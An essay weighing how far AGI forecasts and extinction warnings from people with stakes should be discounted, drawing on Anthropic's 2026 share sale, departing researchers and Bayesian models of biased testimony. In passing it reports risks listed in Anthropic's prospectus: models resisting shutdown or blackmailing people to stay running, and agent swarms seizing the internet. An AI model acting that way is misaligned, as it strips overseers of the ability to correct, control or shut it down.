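This is good evidence against a conspiracy among the largest companies, but it doesn't clear the specialist laboratories. Microsoft and Amazon had large businesses to protect from regulators, whereas a new laboratory with no profits had more to gain from seeming uniquely important. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that AI could cause human extinction.

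Altman talked less about extinction as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, before he co-founded the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023, he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct. In a September 2024 essay, the only downside he specified was job disruption.

One reader of Lovely's article thought it looked like Altman had used fear to raise money for OpenAI, then dropped it when safety became less profitable. Lovely guesses that Altman was sincere in 2015, because the view fitted what else Lovely knew about him and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. Altman may also have changed his mind as he learned more about AI. His record doesn't establish his motives, but he became more reassuring as OpenAI had more to sell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea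 that a large AI company profits from frightening the public.

The companies' response to regulation is also mixed evidence about their motives. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Their opposition shows that they didn't want every law their warnings might inspire. They could still have wanted a different law, because this one would have burdened them and spared smaller competitors.

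Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and then said its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A company that already tests its systems for danger loses less than its rivals when the law requires such tests, so Anthropic could have supported the bill out of fear, self-interest or both.

Private conversations would help to separate those motives. An employee at a leading laboratory told Lovely that they had discussed the subject in very private settings with nearly everyone relevant, and that those people's concern was usually genuine. This is evidence against strategic misstatement, although an anonymous employee may want to defend their colleagues. It can't rule out motivated reasoning, because people who had persuaded themselves would sound just as sincere in private.

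### Anthropic's warnings and its share sale

In September 2026, two months before Anthropic's shares went on sale, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He warned that in six months to a year, AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could seize control of the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Much of what laboratory heads say about danger has no such timeframe.

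People with different interests dismissed Amodei's call. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that President Donald Trump called the laboratories' concerns a hoax, Huang called them a distraction, and Chinese state media described Anthropic's announcement as a response to Chinese competition. Altman and Musk, who run competing laboratories, echoed the call.

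It isn't obvious how a slowdown would have helped Anthropic. It might have preserved the company's lead or, if the company was behind, given it time to catch up. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models struggled against OpenAI's over the summer and then regained the lead with a new version of its Opus model, so either motive would have been plausible at some point that autumn.

Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) points out that Anthropic released that model ten days after Amodei published his essay. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will let outside evaluators in voluntarily but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too, so the release didn't break a promise. The call therefore required little sacrifice from Anthropic, which makes it weak evidence of sincerity. But a company that truly feared a race might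 also think it pointless to drop out alone.

The prospectus looks like stronger evidence, because a company can face legal action over what it tells investors. A draft that Reuters saw in September had a main body of 261 pages, with roughly 80 on risks and 48 on the business. In the version Anthropic made public in October, risks took up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These risks included models that resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

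American securities law gives a company its own reason to write such pages. Item 105, reproduced in National Law Review, requires companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment "speculative or risky". Listing a danger can also protect a company later. If something goes wrong and the share price falls, shareholders may sue on the grounds that they didn't know about the problem, and the company can reply that it was in the filing. Levine (2026), in *Nobody Can Read the Prospectus*, says this defence doesn't work very often but is better than having no warning to point to.

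The warnings themselves pose less legal risk to companies. Katten's *recent cases clarify when risk disclosures trigger liability* quotes a 2024 ruling in which the court called decisions upholding fraud claims over the wording of a risk warning "relatively uncommon". A lawyer who thought AI would never kill anyone could therefore still advise Anthropic to mention the possibility. Anthropic's staff had talked publicly about extinction by the time of the filing, so leaving out the risk would have been hard to defend.

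The law required Anthropic to list its risks, but the company and its lawyers had some choice about how much to say, and they chose to say a lot. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share listings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. But SpaceX, which went public five months earlier, used only about 38 pages for its list, even though it owns the AI laboratory xAI and Musk has warned about extinction for more than a decade.

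The law also affects what the pages discuss, because they are meant to describe harm to an investment. Boston 25 News quotes a passage about models developing too quickly for Anthropic to make them safe, which ends by saying that this "could adversely affect our business". Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article based on reporting by Politico, says that the filing attributes the warning about humanity's survival to researchers and policymakers. This helps explain how Mowshowitz could finish 93 pages of risks and still think Anthropic had played down the danger.

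Anthropic's warnings may hurt its business, which counts against the charge that they are marketing. Newsbeast also reports that the company told investors its public positions on AI safety and regulation had attracted criticism from influential politicians and regulators. Anthropic said this could lead to investigations, unfavourable treatment in government contracts and visa problems for its staff.

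The State of AI, a website about the industry, is less generous about the years before the share sale. It argues that extinction had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss, because the subject set the company apart as the safety-conscious laboratory. It expected a prospectus to be different because officers and directors have to sign it. Signing does increase the legal risk of making a false statement, but it also gives the signatories a reason to include every danger that anyone might later accuse them of hiding. The extra pages are therefore weaker evidence of what the signatories believe than the legal threat suggests.

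Investors bought despite the warnings. On 19 November, the shares opened 34% above their sale price and closed 17% above it, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). An investor could take the danger seriously and still buy. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Anyone choosing between the two can therefore ignore that outcome, however likely they think it is.

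Anthropic's founders kept nearly all their shares. They sold just over 23 million, worth about $1.9 billion at the sale price. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives a Reuters estimate that their stakes were worth nearly $150 billion in total, so they sold a little over 1%. People who secretly expected AI to stall would probably have wanted to sell more. However, a large sale would have alarmed buyers and might have lowered the price of the founders' remaining shares, so their decision to keep them is only mild evidence that they believed their own forecasts.

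Just before the listing, at least 80 technology researchers, executives and academics signed a protest called the "misanthropic statement". The National reports that they accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation and racing to build AI that improves itself. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, said Anthropic's leaders warned the public about self-improving AI but boasted about it to investors as a "competitive advantage".

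This resembles the test Malmendier and Shanthikumar applied to share analysts, who recommended shares to one audience while giving another a modest profit forecast. But Anthropic's two messages don't contradict each other as forecasts, because self-improving AI could be both dangerous and profitable. The prospectus also put both messages in one public document. Tegmark believes the danger is real and was accusing Anthropic of carrying on regardless, which is almost the opposite of accusing it of inventing the danger as marketing.

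The signatories could point to how Anthropic uses its resources. Reuters reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July. That seems low for a company that talks about extinction, though some safety research needs little computing power.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to "either business or political pressure" in deciding how fast to develop its systems. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports both this promise and the company's commitments to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Those commitments would make a long pause extremely expensive. Holding back a profitable model for a year despite them would be much better evidence of sincerity than a promise or a list of risks.

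### Salaries at MIRI and profits at Mechanize

People who want to halt AI development and people who want to speed it up have also accused each other of having financial motives. MIRI argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone. Mechanize, which three researchers from Epoch AI founded in April 2025, wants to automate all work. It builds simulated tasks that AI companies can use to train their systems. Those who want a halt point out that Mechanize's founders will profit if AI development continues, and their opponents reply that donors who fear AI development pay the salaries of MIRI's staff.

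Mechanize and MIRI are each right that the other has a stake. Mechanize's founders have more to gain, since shares can multiply in value many times and a salary can't. But a MIRI employee could still find it hard to give up a belief that their income, friends and reputation depend on.

A simple money motive doesn't fit MIRI's history very well. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, to create superintelligence quickly. Within a few years, he decided that superintelligence would be dangerous by default, when hardly any donors were interested in that danger. In 2020, MIRI told its supporters that its main research effort since 2017 had largely failed. A charity that cared mostly about donations would have had good reason to report more promising results. MIRI later shifted from research to persuading governments and the public to stop the AI race.

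Status is a more plausible influence. Yudkowsky has been known for about two decades for predicting disaster, and in 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He would find it embarrassing to conclude now that AI was fairly safe. But status can't explain his early change of mind, because he had already argued publicly for the view he abandoned.

The forecasts of Mechanize's founders don't fit a simple money motive either. They said their potential market was all the wages paid in the world, about $60 trillion a year, compared with the $40 trillion in Anthropic's prospectus. Investors would presumably like to hear that AI will capture those wages soon. Yet in the week the founders announced the company, two of them, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in an episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

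A late date could also help them because, if automation arrives gradually, governments will have time to adapt and a company that speeds it up will seem less reckless. But the third founder, Matthew Barnett, argued against an indefinite pause in AI development in 2023, before the company existed, so he didn't adopt at least that view to protect the business.

The three founders later published a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, arguing that the book's theory was unfalsifiable. If they are right, nothing that happens before the predicted catastrophe could prove MIRI wrong. Whether this criticism is sound doesn't depend on whether MIRI's staff are paid.

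### Forecasts before and after

If a stake influences a forecast, the forecast should change after the stake does, and in a direction that suits the new stake. If the forecast changes first, it may have been the reason for taking on or giving up the stake. The five people below publicly broke with an employer.

| Person | Change of stake | Forecast before | Forecast after | What changed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
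| Geoffrey Hinton | Left Google, May 2023 | 30 to 50 years or more, then 20 years or less | 5 to 20 years | Forecast |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Left OpenAI, April 2024, risking his shares | Automation of nearly all remote jobs in about four years (2023) | Even chance of AGI by 2027 | Stake; the forecast hardly moved |
| Jacob Coxon | Left Anthropic, September 2026, before his shares vested | No well-known forecast | AI could kill everyone | Unknown |
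| Yann LeCun | Left Meta to found a company, late 2025 | Language models won't reach human-level AI | The same | Stake; the forecast didn't move |
| Ege Erdil | Left Epoch AI to co-found Mechanize, April 2025 | Automation of nearly all remote jobs in about 40 years (2023) | Automation of remote work in about 20 years | Unclear |

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent deep learning, had worked at Google since it bought his company in 2013. When he announced he was leaving, he told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. He said he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google. He also thought that, at 75, he was getting too old for detailed technical work.

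His forecast had changed while he was still at Google. In a CBS interview in March 2023, he said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but that it might now take 20 years or less. After leaving, he predicted five to 20 years, without much confidence. Leaving Google therefore can't have caused the initial change, though he may already have been planning to go.

Hinton also gave a technical reason for changing his mind. Many copies of an AI system can each learn from different data and share what they have learned almost instantly, which people can't do. He came to think this might make digital systems better learners than brains. A wish to justify his life's work doesn't explain his new view well, because he said part of him now regretted that work.

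Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. The company asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. The New York Times put the value of his shares at about $1.7 million, and he said they made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat the following month, after it became public, but he couldn't have known this would happen when he refused.

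He had published short timelines before and during his time at the company. In late 2023, his median for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs was about four years away. Two months after he left, he gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. The questions differ slightly, but there is no sign that owning the shares or nearly losing them moved his date much. His shift towards longer timelines in 2025 went against the interests of his own non-profit.

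The money Kokotajlo risked is good evidence that he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI, but weaker evidence about his timeline. As with bets, money may matter less to someone who expects AI to bring disaster or enormous wealth within a few years.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and warned that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", as quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). He left before his shares vested, or became his to keep, so he gave up future pay, whereas Kokotajlo risked something he already had. With a share sale only weeks away, Coxon probably gave up a great deal of money.

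Coxon had no well-known forecast from before he joined Anthropic, so we can't tell whether working there or deciding to leave changed his mind. A colleague's response is more informative. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), said that Coxon was right. Reuters reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He still worked for the company, yet his warning was much the same as that of Coxon, who had given up his shares.

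That agreement suggests that keeping a job at Anthropic doesn't force people to play down the danger. It doesn't show that either man is unbiased, since both had worked among people with similar fears. We also probably hear more about researchers who resign because AI seems likely to destroy the world than about those who resign because progress seems disappointing.

LeCun's stake changed in the opposite direction. In late 2025, he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company based on world models, which are systems that learn how their surroundings behave and predict what will happen next. He now has money as well as his reputation at stake in his claim that language models won't lead to human-level AI. But he had already made the same argument in 2022, when he set out his alternative in a long paper. Meta was about to spend huge sums on language models, so his view didn't suit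 his employer.

His timeline did become somewhat shorter before he left. In March 2024, he told Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That October, he said it would take several years, if not a decade. He hadn't yet founded the company, though he may already have hoped that his own approach would be the one to succeed.

Erdil is the only one of the five whose known forecast moved in a direction that clearly suited a new financial stake. In late 2023, while he was at Epoch AI, his median estimate was that AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs in about 40 years. In April 2025, the month he and his colleagues announced Mechanize, he gave a median of 20 years for the full automation of remote work. Starting the company could have influenced his forecast, or he could have started it because he had already come to expect automation sooner.

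A third possibility is that new evidence changed Erdil's forecast and the company had no effect. Many forecasters without a new stake moved in the same direction during those years, as AI systems improved quickly. Erdil's date was still late for someone in his position. He argued that AI's economic impact was growing fast enough to automate all remote work in about a decade, but that this growth would probably slow down. A founder who wanted to please investors could have left out the slowdown and forecast ten years.

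Amodei stayed at Anthropic and his stake grew enormously, but his fears and hopes about AI remained steady. In 2023, he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at between 10% and 25%. In September 2025, when Anthropic was worth about $183 billion, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. In October 2024, he wrote that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. By the day of the listing, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion at the sale price, and he said that AI could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade.

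Lovely noticed a change in Amodei's emphasis. The 2024 essay was partly an attempt to correct his reputation as a pessimist, and a speaker can sound more hopeful by spending more time on the benefits, even if the probabilities stay the same. On the day of the listing, Amodei named misuse, economic disruption and loss of control as serious risks, but he described them as avoidable and, according to Anews, did not put a number on them.

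## How far to discount a claim, and whether the motive matters

An argument that AGI will arrive by 2030 is no weaker because the person making it owns shares in an AI company. C. S. Lewis illustrated the general point in 1941 with a man who does his accounts and concludes that he has a large bank balance. Anyone who suspects wishful thinking has to check his arithmetic, because studying his psychology will never show how much money he has. His wishes matter only if someone finds a mistake, which they may then help to explain.

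Lewis complained that people had begun to assume an opponent was wrong, without checking his claim, and go straight to explaining how he had become so silly. He called this habit Bulverism, after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver, who discovered it at age five. Bulver's father had correctly argued that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and Bulver's mother replied that he only said so because he was a man.

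Philosophers call the wider mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy. Lewis saw that both sides of a dispute can commit it. Pointing to a side's investors or book sales doesn't refute its forecast. If it did, each side could refute the other, and AGI would be neither near nor far away, which is impossible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence* (2007) that bad reasons for a belief don't support the opposite belief. In a later article with the same title, he gave the example of people who believe in flying saucers for terrible reasons. Such people would probably exist whether or not aliens did, so they aren't evidence against aliens. Yudkowsky wrote that "one does not properly conclude not-X, but rather calls it all not-evidence".

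### Arguments and testimony

Nobody can check a predicted date for AGI the way anyone with the ledger can check the man's accounts. Much of what the head of an AI lab knows is also secret. When Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, outsiders could study public test scores, but they had to take his word for what was happening inside Anthropic.

Motives do matter when a listener relies on someone's word. Testimony is evidence only because people are more likely to say something when it is true than when it is false. If a speaker would say it either way, the listener learns nothing from hearing it. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a reply to Yudkowsky's later article, illustrates this with two respected Mormon archaeologists. One claims to have found that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, and the other that Zulus descend from Australian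 aborigines. The claims sound equally unlikely, but the second deserves more attention because Mormons have a religious reason to believe the first, while nobody has an obvious reason to invent the second.

By the same reasoning, a founder's claim that AI will soon do most office work is weaker evidence than the same claim from someone who gains nothing by it. But the reply to Yudkowsky also limits the discount. A speaker's motive can be a reason to ignore a claim, but not to think it less likely than before the speaker made it. The exception, as a commenter pointed out, is a speaker who is more likely to say something when it is false. Few forecasters are like that, since even a founder who exaggerates progress will say "soon" at least as often when AGI is near as when it is distant.

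### Evidence the speaker leaves out

Motives can also affect which arguments a listener hears. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagines a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie, but he can choose which facts to mention. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and that boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to have a blue stamp. This is true and relevant, but with enough facts to choose from, he could convince a naive listener of almost anything.

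Yudkowsky gives a simpler example with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side two-thirds of the time. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. How likely is it that the coin favours heads?

The answer depends on how the speaker chose those tosses. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. If the speaker picked the three tosses before seeing any results, the odds are 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the speaker reported every head, the other seven tosses must have been tails, and the probability falls to 6%. If the speaker would have reported three heads from any sequence that contained them, the probability is about 59%, because ten tosses usually include at least three heads even if the coin favours tails.

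A laboratory reporting that its system beat human experts on three tests is in a similar position. Listeners need to know how many tests it ran and whether it would have published a defeat. They should ask the same of a sceptic who presents three absurd mistakes by a chatbot, because the sceptic may have asked it ten questions or ten thousand.

Yudkowsky goes further in *The Bottom Line*, arguing that a hired arguer's written conclusion is evidence only of which side paid more. That is true of the conclusion, but the argument for it can still be informative, because false claims are often harder to defend. If a spokesman could produce a convincing case 90% of the time for a true claim and 45% of the time for a false one, a convincing case would double the odds that the claim was true.

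A weak argument can rationally move a listener away from the speaker's view if the speaker has held back less favourable ones. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* describes this with a statistical model in which each argument is like a measurement and the listener estimates the average of them all, including those held back. Suppose a company about to sell shares presents its best evidence that AGI is near, and the evidence is modest. Investors can infer that the company probably has nothing much better, unless it is keeping a system secret. Likewise, a sceptic who has spent years looking for failures and can find only a few trick questions should make us less sceptical.

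Hearing both sides helps, and courts rely on either the prosecution or the defence having a reason to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks that two clever arguers are almost as useful as one honest inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but that many real questions have more. A debate between a founder who expects AGI by 2030 and a sceptic who thinks it will never arrive could easily leave out the possibility that it comes in 2045, or that it comes soon and changes less than either expects.

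He also warns against using selection as an excuse, as in "That argument was filtered, therefore I can ignore it." People who already follow a debate usually know the best arguments for their own side, so when an opponent leaves those out, they have no reason to assume there is more evidence in their favour that they haven't seen. Someone hearing about AGI for the first time, from a single speaker, has much better reason to be suspicious.

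### When an influence is a reason for doubt

Philosophers have a related debate about beliefs that come partly from irrelevant influences, such as a person's upbringing or school. For example, the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. People who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed that he might believe in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford.

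An AI researcher could have the same worry. Suppose she had job offers from a laboratory where nearly everyone expects AGI by 2030 and a university where hardly anyone does. She chose the laboratory because she liked the city, and now she expects AGI by 2030 too. If she had taken the university job, she would probably forecast a different date.

The philosopher Roger White doubts that such a discovery matters in itself. In *You just believe that because* (2010), he argues that its force comes from something else, such as disagreement. Cohen should instead be troubled that intelligent people who know the arguments reach the opposite conclusion, or would if asked. On this view, once we know how informed forecasters disagree about AGI, we learn nothing more by finding out who owns shares.

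In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) argues that an influence can be a separate reason for doubt if it is evidence of error. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a video and then read data about whether pets help chronically ill patients. One participant finds overwhelming evidence that they do and buys her grandmother a puppy. The experimenters then tell her that half of the participants saw a video with hidden images designed to make them misread the data, but they won't say which half she was in.

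The participant can't reassure herself by remembering how convincing the data were, because everyone who saw the hidden images found the data convincing. She now has a 50% chance of being one of those people and should become less confident. An experimenter could also have been influenced by hidden images at some point in her life, but she has no particular reason to think so. Vavova concludes that we should revise a belief to the extent that we have good reason to think we are mistaken. That reason has to be independent of the belief and of the arguments for it.

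For AGI forecasts, then, owning shares is a reason for doubt only because studies of other people show that similar stakes can affect judgement, though the effect in experiments was often small. A founder who forecasts AGI for 2030 can't rule out bias just by rereading her own argument, since she would find it convincing even if she were biased. She would need other evidence, such as a good record on similar questions.

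Vavova also considers the view that the same evidence can support more than one reasonable conclusion, which describes AGI timelines fairly well. Even when a forecast stays within the reasonable range, a biased forecaster can violate their own standards for judging evidence. For example, they might dismiss a discouraging test as too artificial, then rely on an encouraging one that is just as artificial. Critics can point out that inconsistency without proving the forecast unreasonable.

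Her principle doesn't specify how much to revise a belief. That depends on how harmful the influence is and how likely it is to have had an effect. In some cases, people can't correct a belief at all because they don't know which way the influence biased them.

### Discounting a yes-or-no claim

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years, and then hears a speaker say "soon" or "not soon". To update, the listener multiplies the odds that the statement is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the speaker is to make the statement if it is true than if it is false.

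Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI is near. A neutral but fallible speaker might say "soon" with probability 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it isn't. The speaker is four times as likely to say "soon" if AGI is near, so hearing it raises the listener's estimate to 50%. A founder with a stake in short timelines might say "soon" with probability 0.95 if AGI is near and 0.6 if it isn't. The founder is only about 1.6 times as likely to say it if AGI is near, so the listener's estimate rises to 28%.

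| Speaker | After hearing "soon" | After hearing "not soon" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 6% |
| Founder who gains from "soon" | 28% | 3% |
| Sceptic who gains from "not soon" | 67% | 14% |

The founder's stake makes "soon" less informative and "not soon" more informative. "Not soon" is a statement against interest, meaning the speaker would be worse off if people believed it. This founder would say it 40% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false, so hearing it lowers the listener's probability of "soon" to 3%. The same answer from the neutral speaker would lower it only to 6%. The sceptic in the table has an equal but opposite stake, so "soon" is their more informative answer.

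Ignoring everyone with a stake would mean losing some of the most informative statements, those that people make against their own interests. Critics of AI companies sometimes ask why anyone listens to their leaders about AGI, when nobody would trust tobacco executives about the safety of cigarettes. But people would have had excellent reason to believe a tobacco executive who said that cigarettes were deadly.

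If the founder says "soon" and the sceptic says "not soon", as their stakes would lead us to expect, the two effects cancel out and the listener stays at 20%. If both say "soon", the listener's probability rises to 76%, assuming that they formed their views independently.

A listener can also use this arithmetic to check for gullibility. In the example, the founder will say "soon" about two-thirds of the time, which raises the listener's probability by about 8 points, and "not soon" the other third, which lowers it by about 17 points. These changes balance on average. Someone who expects AGI sooner after nearly every founder's speech is therefore probably discounting too little, since they should have expected to hear most of those speeches.

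Statements against interest are harder to recognise when we aren't sure what the speaker wants. A founder who says "not soon" may be trying to reassure regulators. Suppose the founder is equally likely to gain from saying "soon" or "not soon". Hearing "not soon" would then lower the listener's probability of "soon" only to 11%, so the statement is less informative than it would be from a neutral speaker.

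That uncertainty is the main difficulty in judging Anthropic's warnings about extinction, which could help or hurt its business. The AI Futures Project is a somewhat clearer case, because it had little to gain by reporting that progress had been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. Even so, admitting a mistake can earn a forecaster a reputation for honesty.

### Discounting a date

Most forecasters give a date rather than a yes or no. Suppose a listener's best guess for AGI is 2045, with a standard deviation of ten years, and a founder says 2029. The listener thinks that the founder's forecasts usually miss by about five years for reasons unrelated to their stake. If all these uncertainties follow bell curves, the listener should move part of the way from 2045 towards the founder's date. The fraction is

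*w* = *P*² / (*P*² + *E*² + *U*²)

where *P* is the standard deviation of the listener's own guess, *E* is the founder's ordinary error, and *U* is the listener's uncertainty about how biased the founder is.

| What the listener assumes about bias | Founder's date after correction | Fraction moved | New best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 2029 | 0.80 | 2032 |
| Exactly five years too early | 2034 | 0.80 | 2036 |
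| About five years too early, give or take ten | 2034 | 0.44 | 2040 |

The listener who knows the exact bias adds five years to the founder's date and then trusts it as much as any other forecast. Even a 15-year bias would do no harm if everyone knew its size, because people could correct for it in full. Uncertainty about its size does as much damage here as the bias itself, since each delays the best guess by about four years.

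The uncertain listener can't tell how much the founder is exaggerating, so they rely more on their own guess and stay less sure of the answer. Their standard deviation falls from ten years to about seven and a half, compared with four and a half for someone who knows the bias exactly.

The bias figures in this example are invented, because nobody has measured the bias in a founder's AGI date, but they are not absurd. Musk's two-year forecast for self-driving cars was wrong by more than eight years, while Amodei's forecast about code at Anthropic was wrong by months. Someone who knew only that a forecast came from a company's chief executive would have trouble narrowing the range of possible errors much.

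A track record would help the listener estimate the founder's bias. Suppose the founder had made five similar forecasts whose dates had passed, and they had been five years too early on average. The listener's uncertainty about the bias would fall from ten years to about two, and their best guess would move from 2040 to between 2036 and 2037. Past errors can be a reason to take a forecaster more seriously, as long as the errors are consistent. But the past forecasts would have to be about similarly distant and difficult events. A record of predicting test scores six months ahead is much weaker evidence of someone's bias over 20 years.

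The formula also applies only if the founder has private information or better judgement than the listener. If both have simply studied the same public charts of AI progress, the listener has already used that evidence to arrive at 2045 and would be counting it twice by moving towards 2029. The same would be true if the forecast came from a professor with no shares who relied on those charts, so this objection doesn't depend on motive.

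### Whether the kind of motive matters

Three people might predict that AGI will arrive in 2029. One hopes that it will cure her heart disease, another owns shares in an AI laboratory, and the third enjoys being known for bold predictions. If a listener thinks each prediction is about five years too early, give or take ten, the formula gives 2040 in all three cases, because it doesn't take the reason for the bias into account.

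Knowing the motive can still help a listener estimate the size, direction and predictability of the bias. It can also suggest whether other speakers share the bias and whether the speaker privately believes the slanted forecast.

| | Survival | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Unknown for AGI dates | Small in experiments, sometimes larger among share analysts | Unknown, since no experiment has isolated it |
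| Direction | Earlier for those hoping for a cure, later for those afraid of AI | Earlier for a laboratory raising capital, later for a rival approach | Depends on the audience |
| Predictability | Low, because people often keep their hopes private | Higher if the speaker's shareholdings are public | Low, unless we know whom the speaker wants to impress |
| Shared by others | Possibly, among people who hope to live much longer | Often, among people who need the same investors | In a herd, but not in a contest for attention |
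| Private belief | Usually slanted too | Sometimes slanted too | Sometimes slanted too |

Money is easier to correct for than other motives because it is easier to see, which may also be why people often treat it as the most corrupting. A listener who knows that a founder has billions of dollars at stake can allow for it, but may not know that an independent commentator is terrified of dying or has promised friends that AGI will never work. Discounting only for money would give the commentator's forecast too much weight, even if money caused larger biases on average.

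Whether speakers share a bias matters most when we hear from many of them. Suppose ten founders all say 2029, each with the same average bias and the same uncertainty as before. If their biases are unrelated, much of the difference between those biases will average out, and the listener's best guess should move to about 2035. If all ten share one bias, perhaps because they need money from the same investors, only their ordinary errors will average out. The best guess then stays at almost 2040, about half a year earlier than after hearing one founder.

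A unanimous panel can therefore be hardly more informative than one of its members. The same is true of ten academics who would all look foolish to the same colleagues if they predicted AGI soon. Two speakers whose different stakes push them in the same direction, such as a founder and a patient hoping for a cure, may be more informative together than two founders, because their biases are less likely to be the same size.

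Private belief matters because contradictions like those Malmendier and Shanthikumar found among share analysts can expose a founder who exaggerates deliberately, but not one who has convinced herself. A deliberate exaggerator can also respond to the discount by exaggerating more, as in the model of cheap talk. A wishful thinker has no reason to do this, because she believes the date she gives.

If an exaggerator's forecast and a wishful thinker's are equally biased and equally uncertain, they give us equal reason to expect AGI in a particular year. We may still reasonably blame the exaggerator more, and a court might treat the two people differently.

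### Whether listeners discount enough

People who work out how far to discount a claim may not apply that discount. The stock market offers some of the best evidence on what people do, because researchers can see how they trade after hearing from someone with a stake. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange records to compare large trades, which mostly come from institutions, with small trades, which mostly come from individuals.

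Large traders treated analysts' stock recommendations as if they were one step too positive. They bought after a "strong buy", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". They discounted recommendations even more when the analyst worked for the bank that had underwritten the shares. Small traders took recommendations literally, buying after both "buy" and "strong buy" and doing nothing after "hold".

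*Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, an earlier version of the study, reports that small traders did not distinguish between analysts whose bank had underwritten the shares and other analysts. The small traders' way of following recommendations produced worse returns than expected. Besides naivety, Malmendier and Shanthikumar mention the cost of getting information as a possible explanation. Someone with a few hundred dollars to invest might not find it worthwhile to learn who had underwritten every share.

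The difference also appeared when analysts were misleading the public. *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) examines 50 cases from the Global Settlement in which analysts' public statements differed from their private beliefs. During these periods, small trades were mostly purchases and large trades were mostly sales. Institutions reduced their holdings, and more investors bet that the shares would fall.

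Institutions may have had better information about the companies as well as a better understanding of the analysts, so these cases don't prove that institutions applied the right discount. But the cases suggest that people with money and experience can protect themselves from a biased speaker while others lose. Someone who reads a chief executive's AGI date in a newspaper is probably more like a small trader than an institution.

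In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether it helps to tell people about an adviser's conflict of interest. Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar with advice from another participant, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high, and in some cases the guesser was told this.

Cain and colleagues found that people generally discounted biased advice too little, even when the adviser had disclosed a stake in the outcome. Disclosure could also make the advice worse, because advisers seemed to feel freer to exaggerate once they had disclosed. They also had a strategic reason to exaggerate, since they expected the people they advised to discount what they said.

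An invented example shows how disclosing a financial interest could harm listeners. Suppose a founder expects AGI in 2036. If nobody knows about her shares, she says 2033 and people believe her, so they expect AGI three years earlier than she does. If she has to mention her shares, she says 2029 and people cautiously add two years. They then expect AGI in 2031, five years earlier than she does, although they feel less gullible.

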